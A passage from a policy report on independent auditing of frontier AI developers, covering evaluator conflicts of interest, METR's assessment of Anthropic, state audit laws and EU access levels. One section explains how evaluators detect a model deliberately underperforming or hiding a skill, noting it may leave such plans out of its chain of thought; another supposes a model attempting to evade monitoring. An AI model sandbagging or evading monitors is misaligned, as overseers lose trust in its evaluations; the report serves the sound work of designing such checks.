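2. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
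3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies should limit non-disclosure agreements, let evaluators speak promptly and without a filter to the board, and allow them to publish findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for choosing reasonable methods or reaching unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that will continue even if they upset the company.
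5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, such as the senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments, and should be able to talk to relevant staff candidly and one to one. Customers' and other third parties' sensitive data would be an exception.

The first condition goes well beyond AEF-1's rule on control. Anthropic does not control Accenture, so section 2.2 might well allow Accenture to evaluate Anthropic, but the letter would rule this out because the two companies have a joint business group.

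Direct contact with the board would guard against the kind of rewriting alleged in the Google Bard case, because embedded evaluators would not need a manager to pass on their findings.

The redaction condition limits how long a company has to review a report and what it can remove. A deadline prevents a company from suppressing a report by never finishing its review, though the letter doesn't propose a number of days. A company may redact to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. These grounds are broad enough to cover a lot of evidence. Anthropic could have cited both intellectual property and public safety for what it removed from METR's November report. The word "critical" should narrow the grounds, but the letter doesn't specify who decides whether an interest is critical.

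The fourth condition is also hard to enforce against the most likely form of retaliation, which is choosing a different evaluator next time. An evaluator can point to a lawsuit or a cancelled grant, but a developer need not explain why it chose someone else, and it may have a good reason.

The signatories signed as individuals, so the letter doesn't bind their employers. Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance all signed. Two months later Transluce accepted an assignment at OpenAI in which OpenAI approves which researchers Transluce may interview, which falls short of the candid access in the fifth condition. Transluce may have been right to accept these terms, but doing so makes it harder for the next evaluator to insist on the full conditions. The letter acknowledges that its conditions need to be standardised and enforced, and cites AEF-1 as an early example.

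### METR's November assessment and its disclosures

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, includes the kind of disclosures AEF-1 calls for. The report is a useful test of the checklist because METR had unusually good access and Anthropic cut an unusual amount of material.

METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, who spent eleven weeks on the work and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news site's summary of the assessment. They examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. This was far more time than AEF-1's 20 business days. Bot Mutiny also reports what METR disclosed about the process:

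- METR took no payment. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.
- One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.
- Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this.
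- METR's willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

The team member declined the job offer, but a person who hopes for an offer may be reluctant to annoy the company before it arrives. Readers would need to know when the talks took place and which parts of the analysis the person handled, but Bot Mutiny's summary gives neither. The colleague's review is a safeguard against a slanted calculation. It would be less effective against a question that the team member chose not to ask, because the reviewer would see only the work that existed.

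It also isn't clear which result Anthropic would have preferred. A doubled pace of improvement was awkward after Amodei's call for a slowdown, but Anthropic was preparing for a public share offering later that month that could become the largest ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Investors might welcome faster improvement. A reader who knows about the job talks therefore can't assume that any bias made the estimate too low.

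METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, was more clearly unfavorable. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic had set a line its models would cross once they sped up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then the company planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happened in its AI development. In August Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that line. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also wrote that the public version of Anthropic's report understated the acceleration. A team trying to please Anthropic would probably have left both points out.

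Without the disclosure, few readers would have known that METR had planned the check that Anthropic dropped. Anthropic may have had an ordinary reason to drop it, such as the difficulty of deciding which experiments count as safety work, or it may have expected an embarrassing answer. Readers can't tell which, but they know not to take METR's silence on the subject as reassurance.

The redaction statement is also specific enough to be useful. METR wrote that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk despite the cuts, and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR warned that it couldn't describe some of the cuts clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

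Enough detail remained for readers to test part of the main estimate against METR's own figures. METR calculated that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

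METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is much harder to check. If the pace has doubled, AI accounts for 0.8 of the added 1.0, and without it Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR published one step, in which it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on the rest, so the disclosures about staff and future access matter more for this figure than for the benchmark estimate.

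### Bak-Coleman's objections

Bak-Coleman argues that neither AEF-1 nor the structure of the Forum makes evaluators independent. After he published his first criticism on 28 November, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1. In a second post on 3 December, he complained that the standard ignored the large literature on conflicts of interest. By his count, all of its 39 references are roughly specific to AI, and about a third cite the Forum's own side. He notes that medical journal editors have a conflict-of-interest policy that fits on about a page.

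His best-supported objection is to the employment question, which covers only people who work for the developer and the evaluator at the same time. The journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three examples that the AEF-1 question would miss:

- METR's team member in job talks with Anthropic, for whom METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.
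- Luke Hewitt, who advised OpenAI on persuasion risks and is listed as a contributor to GPT-4o's system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his earlier job.

He is right about the question, but evaluators can disclose more than it requires, as METR did with the job talks. No specific question required that disclosure, though the general wording of section 2.4 arguably did, since a job offer from the company under review is a potential conflict by any ordinary definition. Cunningham's case is better evidence for a longer question. METR apparently didn't think the checklist required it to disclose his recent job at OpenAI, and a reader of the Frontier Risk Report might have wanted to know about it. A question about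 the previous 48 months and any current job talks would probably have revealed all three cases without barring anyone from the work.

The objection about competitors is that section 2.2 forbids control by the developer under test but doesn't mention control by its rivals. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which received investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and now assesses OpenAI's models. He acknowledges that section 2.4 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, and that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The example therefore shows a gap in the rule but no known abuse of it.

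The gap still matters because a rival could use control over an evaluator to obtain secrets or encourage a harsh report. Goodfire may also have had a reason to please OpenAI, which had reportedly considered buying it. Two major American heart associations let expert panel members with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. A similar rule could help evaluators by letting a person with such a tie explain technical details but not decide on conclusions.

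Bak-Coleman illustrates several further objections with an invented evaluator named Andy. Andy gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company, and founds an evaluation organisation with money from his father's charity. His father has also invested in the company. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a well-paid job at the company, and he worries that he will lose the job and his next invitation if his report is unfavourable. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of these conflicts. Andy would still break the general duty in section 2.4 if he kept quiet about them, but that duty relies on him to recognise his own conflicts, and he has a strong incentive not to.

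Disclosures have sometimes also gone further than the checklist on this point. According to NPR, METR disclosed in one report that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with such staff. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This test is better than a list of questions because it covers ties nobody thought to list. But METR applies the test to itself, and an organisation may overestimate how much a reasonable outsider would trust it.

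Bak-Coleman's objection about donors is broader. He argues that rich investors in AI companies fund charities that fund evaluators, and that many of the evaluators' staff have worked at the companies. He cites Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI who now runs Guidelight, another member of the Forum. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good and that takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if a charity linked to BP and Shell funded the organisations that checked the two companies' environmental records.

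The comparison is a persuasive argument for disclosure but a weaker basis for predicting bias. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer a reassuring report, while one who fears that AI will kill everyone might prefer an alarming one, and the same person could have both motives. Readers can't estimate the effect without knowing who the large donors are and what they own, and Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 lets donors' stakes in AI companies go undisclosed. His map of these connections also warrants some caution, since he says he built it with extensive help from AI and asks readers to report errors.

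Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. METR acknowledged this pressure in November and in its footnote to the Hugging Face investigation. METR's history with Anthropic offers some evidence that criticism needn't end a relationship. In its May 2026 review, METR wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion and overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating it fully. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR the data to measure that speedup.

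One case can't show that evaluators are free of this pressure. METR is the best-known organisation in the field, and Anthropic would have attracted attention by dropping it. A small, little-known evaluator could lose its next invitation without anyone noticing.

### Who pays for the work

METR is funded by donations and refuses fees from developers and payments from their employees. This removes the most obvious source of pressure, because a developer such as Anthropic has no payments to withhold. But developers do give METR free tokens, which METR says it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so losing them would affect more than a single project. METR could probably afford to replace many of them. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 in credits, less than 1% of the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in the six months to August 2026.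 METR still depends on developers mainly for access to unreleased models, which it can't buy if they refuse.

Commercial evaluators depend on developers for both. Accenture can hire more people and take on more work than a nonprofit that has to find donors first, and an industry with many new models may need that capacity. Accenture's fee doesn't have to depend on the result, but the client still decides whether to hire it again.

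Two proposals would put an intermediary between the developer and the evaluator. In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie suggested that the largest AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, for example 0.05% of what they invest in general-purpose AI. At the spending levels they used, $19 billion to $100 billion a year, each company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would select and pay the assessors. They compare the current situation with that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

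The fund would also set requirements for assessors and maintain a protected channel for reporting interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. Assessors would rotate after a fixed period so that none became too close to one company. Under the current terms, however, Anthropic keeps the right to approve reports from evaluators it doesn't know well, so frequent rotation could leave more evaluators needing its approval to publish. Rotation would work much better if every qualified assessor had the same right to publish from the first day.

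In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal body to accredit private auditors and assign them to companies. Company fees would fund the body, and joining would be voluntary. Garcia and Siegel Singh chose this structure partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have limited the independence of federal agencies. They want the government to supervise private auditors so that agencies keep a meaningful role.

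| Who pays | Pressure removed | Pressure left |
|---|---|---|
| Donors, with no fees from developers (METR) | loss of income after a harsh report | access, free tokens, donors' interests |
| The developer (Accenture) | the need to find donors | fees, repeat business, access |
| Companies jointly, through a fund (Koivula and Tlaie) | any one company's choice of assessor and control of its pay | the industry's influence over the fund, access |
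| Companies, through a federal clearinghouse (Federation of American Scientists) | the company's choice of auditor | political pressure, companies that stay out, access |

Who chooses the evaluator matters at least as much as who pays it. If a developer paid into a fund but still picked its own evaluator, it could favour lenient ones, and the evaluators would know this. Having a neutral body assign the work removes much of this incentive. Researchers have tested a similar change with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The voluntary clearinghouse would find it harder to remove the incentive, because a company that disliked its auditors could leave and stop paying fees.

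Public involvement also carries the risk that political pressure could keep findings from being published. NIST did not depend on Meta for its budget, yet it never released the testers' report from the Arlington exercise, and the people who spoke to WIRED mostly blamed politics. Garcia and Siegel Singh themselves write of growing partisan influence on agencies. A clearinghouse would therefore need a rule that auditors publish their own reports by a fixed date, without waiting for the agency's approval.

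## Laws that require outside audits, and how much access an audit needs

Illinois has made outside audits compulsory, whereas the assessment fund and the federal clearinghouse are only proposals and the White House Accord is voluntary. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law has the same computing threshold as SB 53, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must hire a third party to audit their compliance every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits.

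California chose instead to regulate the auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that CIO Dive describes as a framework for independent evaluation and audits. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the first bill creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. This probably includes checking whether a company follows the safety framework that SB 53 requires, but probably not ordinary capability tests. The second bill requires a state agency to write criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", but it doesn't require developers to hire one, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

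The table compares the two states' rules. The Illinois answers come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 and SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | large frontier developers, every year | nobody |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | the developer; the fee can't depend on the result | the client; a designated organisation's fee can't depend on the result |
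| Independence | neither side may have a financial interest in the other | no tie likely to impair judgement, no auditing one's own work, no job talks during the audit |
| Records | everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted originals of published documents | no right of access, but the auditor must list material gaps |
| Who receives the full report | the developer | the client |
| What is public | a summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | details of the auditor, but no audit results |
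| Redactions | trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal duties | no rule for audit reports |
| Obstruction or dismissal of the auditor | no specific penalty | no penalty for the client |

### A suppressed finding under the Illinois law

The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks. The company must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and make no materially false statements about that risk. Because the auditor compares the company's conduct with what it promised and published, a company with a weak framework could pass by following it honestly.

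The audit could still uncover a suppressed finding. Suppose a company's framework commits it to testing each new model for attempts to evade monitoring. Staff see six attempts in 200 runs, a manager discards them without a good reason, and the company reports none in its published summary. The auditor can ask for the records behind the summary and count the runs. The auditor must then describe any material deviation from the law's requirements, explain it, and recommend improvements. The lead auditor must sign the report, which names everyone who worked on it and discloses their conflicts of interest.

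The public might learn much less. The developer decides what to redact, and it can cut whatever is necessary to protect one of the interests in the table. It must describe the character of each cut and the reason for it, as far as those interests allow. But the auditor has no legal right to add its own statement about the redactions, and the developer can bind the auditor to confidentiality. If the developer calls its monitoring methods a trade secret, readers may learn that a deviation occurred but not that it involved six hidden attempts.

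State officials can request the report, but they receive the same redacted copy. The law gives them no routine way to get an unredacted one. Its drafters evidently thought officials might obtain one anyway, perhaps through a lawsuit, because the law exempts any unredacted report in officials' possession from freedom-of-information requests. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, so a court could demand it later.

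The developer can also forbid the auditor from taking notes, copying documents or removing them from its offices. These limits make theft harder, but an auditor without notes may struggle to defend a disputed finding. California, by contrast, requires a registered auditor to keep the documents that support its results for at least ten years.

The law is weakest where a company obstructs or replaces its auditor. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and failing to have the required audit performed counts as a violation. Refusing to hand over records isn't a separate violation, though the attorney general could argue that an audit done without the necessary records doesn't meet the law's requirements. Even if that argument succeeded, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company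 covered.

Replacing the auditor would be harder to challenge. A company could see a harsh draft in October, end the contract, and hire another firm that finishes by December. It has to publish an audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but if the first auditor never delivers one, it has nothing from that auditor to publish. It also doesn't have to tell the state that it changed auditors. Banning replacements would go too far, because an auditor may be slow or incompetent. Requiring the company to notify the attorney general, and letting the dismissed auditor reply, would make a harsh draft much harder to hide.

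### Independence under the state laws

Illinois's ban on financial interests would clearly cover shareholdings, so Goodfire could not audit Anthropic if Anthropic still holds the stake it bought in 2025. It is less clear whether the ban would cover Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic, because the law doesn't define "financial interest". California's rule would fit Accenture's case better, because it also covers business relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's objectivity.

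AB 1405 also bars anyone working on a covered audit from seeking, negotiating for or accepting employment with the client during the work. This would have applied to the METR employee who discussed a job at Anthropic if the talks took place during a covered audit. A registered firm also can't assign someone to audit a subject for which that person had material responsibility at the client in the previous 12 months. That look-back period is much shorter than the 48 months that Bak-Coleman cites from *PNAS*, but the AEF-1 question has none. Legislators dropped an earlier provision that banned auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit, so an auditor can join the client as soon as the work ends. An auditor hoping to do that could be lenient without ever mentioning a job.

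The California law gives more protection to a junior auditor whose supervisor softens a finding to please the client. A registered firm must exercise impartial judgement when it reports its conclusions. If an employee has reasonable cause to believe that the firm broke this rule, the firm can't stop the employee from reporting it to the attorney general, to the Labor Commissioner or through the state's misconduct website, and it can't retaliate. The state can investigate and, after giving the firm a chance to respond, remove it from the register. SB 53 gives an evaluator's staff no such protection. But the new law's protection only covers complaints about the auditor, so an employee who discovered that the developer had hidden something would need protection from another law.

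SB 813 was scaled back considerably before it passed. Under an early version described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private organisations would have certified AI models. If someone sued over an injury or damaged property, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for a lenient certifier. In the enacted version, an audit is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but doesn't settle it, so developers have less to gain from a lenient audit but also less reason to pay for any audit. The designated organisations must report to the state every year on their methods, governance and funding, but they don't have to report what they found at any company.

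### The EU's standard of "appropriate" access

The Illinois phrase "reasonably necessary" doesn't specify how much an auditor needs to see. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, is more specific. Developers that sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) works out what that might mean in practice. It doesn't cover who pays an evaluator or what the evaluator can publish.

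As Charnock and colleagues read the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Where the risk and test method warrant it, evaluators should also get the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), information about the training data, the test sets, and past results. Evaluators who monitor a model after release should get the version with the fewest safeguards, along with its chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues infer that pre-release evaluators should get the same access because the security risks are similar.

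Developers have often given outside evaluators much less time, as SecureBio found with Astra. Evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

The Code recognises three standards of appropriate access: accepted "best practice", the more advanced "state of the art", and "more innovative" methods. A standard based on accepted practice is flawed because developers that all give evaluators little access could call that access best practice. The Code's fixed figure of 20 days is useful because it doesn't depend on what companies already do. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the wording is open to interpretation, and that meeting either of the two lower standards isn't necessarily enough to comply.

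They propose three access levels (AL1 to AL3) to match the three standards.

| | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | queries before release, a version without refusal training, raw chain of thought, safety filters on or off | system prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, the company's assertions about its own tests, details of safeguards | at least 20 business days |
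| AL2, "grey-box" | also fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks its words | also detailed test methods and settings | at least 20 business days |
| AL3, "white-box" | also the model's internal states and full control over further training | also full internal test reports and transcripts, breakdowns of the training data | more than 20 business days |

### Testing whether a model conceals an ability

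To see the differences, suppose a model solves only 5 of 100 difficult hacking tasks, and an evaluator wants to know whether it could do better.

An evaluator with access to only the public version of a model can't learn much. When the model fails a task, it may lack the skill, its safety training may make it refuse, a filter may block its answers, or it may be failing on purpose. Rewording the task might get past a refusal, but rate limits may prevent the evaluator from collecting enough results. If the model is dangerous, the evaluator finds out only after the public has it.

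At AL1, the evaluator can switch off the filters and test a version of the model without refusal training. If that version solves 40 tasks, the model already had the skill, and the safety of the public version depends on its safeguards. If it still solves only five, the evaluator can check its chain of thought for signs that it failed on purpose. Finding a plan to fail would be strong evidence that it did, but finding none would be weaker evidence that it didn't, because training may have taught the model to leave such thoughts out.

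AL2 gives the evaluator two better tools. One is the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. If the model would give the correct answer to a multiple-choice question only 1% of the time, an evaluator would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once (0.99 to the power 298 is about 0.05). With token probabilities, the evaluator can read off the 1% after one query. This works well for short answers but less well for a long hacking task, which a model can solve in many ways.

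The other tool is fine-tuning, in which the evaluator briefly trains the model on solved examples and then tests it on new tasks. If a few dozen examples raise its score from 5 to 40, the model probably had most of the skill already, because so few examples could hardly have taught it that much. If the score stays low, the evaluator can be more confident that the model lacks the skill, though different examples might have raised it.

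At AL3, evaluators can also study the model's internal states, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers have studied these states in openly available models to look for patterns linked to lying or deliberate underperformance. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried full white-box access on a closed model. Goodfire's November agreement with OpenAI, which promises "deep access" to internal models, may come close to that level of access.

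Evaluators can use internal records to settle questions that they can't settle by testing the finished model. The records might show that an earlier checkpoint solved 40 of the tasks, or that the developer's own staff got 40 with better software. The evaluator could then ask what had changed. Charnock and colleagues put a company's bare assertions about its tests at the bottom of their scale and full reports with transcripts at the top. OpenAI's answers to METR's questionnaires were mostly assertions, so they rank near the bottom, even though METR had good access to the model itself.

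Illinois law gives auditors access to "materials" but doesn't mention testing, so an auditor might see a company's records without running its model. The auditor could argue that testing is necessary to check the company's claims. But if the company's framework doesn't promise to look for concealed abilities, the company could answer that testing for them is outside the audit.

### The four assurance levels

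Even an evaluator with excellent access may have to trust the company that provides it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably gain work if audits became common.

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system.
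- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. Auditors also examine risks across the whole company.
- **AAL-3** requires auditors to take still less for granted about the company's systems and procedures.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect their conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible and call for research to make them so.

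In the hacking example, an AAL-1 auditor might accept the company's statement that it hadn't trained the model to hide its skill. METR did much the same with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max when it assumed that OpenAI's answers were true. An AAL-2 auditor would look for the answer in training records and interviews, which is closer to what METR's embedded researchers can do at Anthropic. An AAL-4 auditor would also have to establish that nobody had deleted or falsified the relevant records, which isn't feasible yet. For example, OpenAI's first batches of transcripts left out most of the relevant activity in the Hugging Face attack, though nobody has shown that OpenAI meant to mislead the investigators.

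Brundage and colleagues argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. Most outside assessments of AI use only public information, which rarely shows whether someone softened or withheld an unfavourable result. When developers share confidential information, they negotiate a separate contract each time, and the public seldom sees the terms. Developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The cases of METR, Apollo Research and the Hugging Face investigation fit this description well, although the evaluators disclosed more of their terms than most.

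Many assessments also cover only a single model, but a safe model can still cause harm if the company ignores its own alarms or lets someone steal the model. The Illinois audit improves on this because the auditor must assess the company's internal controls and whether senior staff have the power to enforce them. But it happens only once a year, and Brundage and colleagues warn that findings can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. They want audit reports to state the conditions under which the conclusions hold, and they want further reviews after a major release or a serious incident.

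They also want terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and full reports for company boards and sometimes regulators. Illinois has adopted none of these. They say companies should be able to correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

### Security, trade secrets, cost and the shortage of auditors

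Developers have good reason to worry about the deeper levels of access, because the access that best reveals a concealed ability is also the most useful to a thief. With token probabilities, an outsider may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design. Fine-tuning can produce working methods for defeating the model's safeguards, and a malicious evaluator could plan a cyberattack with a version that never refuses requests. People who evaluate several companies might also unintentionally carry one company's ideas to another.

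Charnock and colleagues answer that evaluators can do much of this work remotely while the model stays on the developer's servers. Developers can give them temporary accounts, restrict each person to the necessary files, and log what they open. For the most sensitive material, evaluators can work in a supervised room, as inspectors in other industries do. These precautions would prevent many leaks, but evaluators would still remember a rival's ideas. Some tools that would let evaluators analyse data without seeing it are still too slow or cumbersome for large models. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers, because they think it unlikely to pose significant security risks and expect existing technical and legal safeguards to deal with any that remain. Their claim that developers can "likely" manage the risks is reasonable, but they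 support it mostly with comparisons to other industries.

To protect trade secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information to only a few members of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Companies already share secrets in similar ways with financial auditors and possible buyers. Another suggestion is to have an AI system summarise or analyse documents that are too sensitive to share. In the Hugging Face investigation, however, the researchers caught some of their AI agents' mistakes only by reading the originals, which auditors who received only a summary couldn't do.

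The X Radio, a local news outlet, reports that Illinois lawmakers amended their bill to address concerns from Anthropic and others. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, the contents of an audit and the protection of proprietary information.

Audits also take staff time and can delay a release. A developer needs people to set up secure access, supervise visitors and answer questions. A model may also change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the results no longer describe the released version. Charnock and colleagues recommend appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms such as AEF-1 to shorten negotiations.

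The two states' laws limit the cost in other ways. Illinois exempts smaller companies from its audit requirement and lets developers comply through an equivalent federal law if Congress passes one. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept, as far as practicable, existing audits that meet its requirements.

The shortage of qualified auditors may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. Freedman estimates that there are a few dozen AI evaluation organisations worldwide, but many of these have never audited a company's internal controls. Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public hearings, reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors. She warned that a register without such standards would encourage work of questionable quality and "breed distrust". Rob Ellerveld of the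 Transparency Coalition supported the bill and compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses rely on.

Legislators have since moved the deadline for opening the register to 2029, two years later than in an earlier draft, and the criteria for designated organisations are due a year before that. But Bennett's objection still applies to the register, because an auditor can register by paying a fee and describing its services and methods, and the state must publish a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. Designation under SB 813 should be a better sign of quality if the agency sets demanding criteria.

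California also lets licensed accountants meet many of the new requirements by following their own profession's standards. This could increase the supply of auditors fairly quickly. Accountants have long experience with records and conflicts of interest, but few could tell whether a model was hiding an ability, so they would need to hire people who can.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations with different skills form joint teams, and that the field accredit auditors at several levels. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit listed companies in the United States. The new body could withdraw accreditation from an auditor that did poor work.

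Illinois requires audits from 2028, whether or not a system for checking auditors' qualifications exists by then. Its law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and experience with experts in frontier AI safety. It doesn't create a body to check these qualifications in advance, so each developer will have to judge whether the auditor it wants to hire is qualified.

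## What has been measured: pollution audits in Gujarat and antidepressant trials

Under the Illinois law, developers will choose and pay the auditors who check them, and no one seems to have measured how often this arrangement distorts findings about AI. A search of research preprints turned up no field study that compares AI evaluators' reports with an independent record of what they found. The search didn't cover the wider web, so such a study may exist.

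The nearest match is a simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which models "evaluator capture" in a market of invented developers. A developer can inflate its results by running a test several times and submitting only the best score. This raises the expected score by roughly σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and N is the number of attempts. For ten attempts the formula gives about 2.1 standard deviations, which is too high; the actual figure for normally distributed scores is about 1.5. The size of the effect is a good reason to ask how many times a developer ran a test, but a simulation can't establish how often real developers do this. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) covers real evaluations, including 248 sources that appeared after a model's release, 211 of them entirely by third parties, but it surveys published results and so can't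 count unpublished ones.

Researchers in two other fields have checked reported results against an independent record. In Gujarat, India, they had factories' pollution measured again after the auditors had left. In the United States, they compared a drug regulator's files on antidepressant trials with what medical journals had published.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Normally, each plant chooses and pays a private audit firm. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send their report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

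Plants, auditors and officials all told researchers that the audits were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of a firm that filed inaccurate reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, cost about 40,000 rupees to do in full, so many auditors evidently skipped some measurements.

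Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under the new system for the audit years 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

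- **Random assignment:** the researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
- **Central payment:** auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, initially 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
- **Repeat measurements:** staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
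- **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only:** the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges were good checkers because they weren't allowed to audit these plants themselves, so they had no customers to please. Late in the second year, they also took unannounced readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect a check. These readings showed how inaccurate the ordinary reports were.

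For particulate matter, a common air pollutant, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit. The colleges' repeat readings showed that 59% did. Auditors also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. When a plant is over the limit, a false reading just below it is less conspicuous than a very low one. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, probably because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure.

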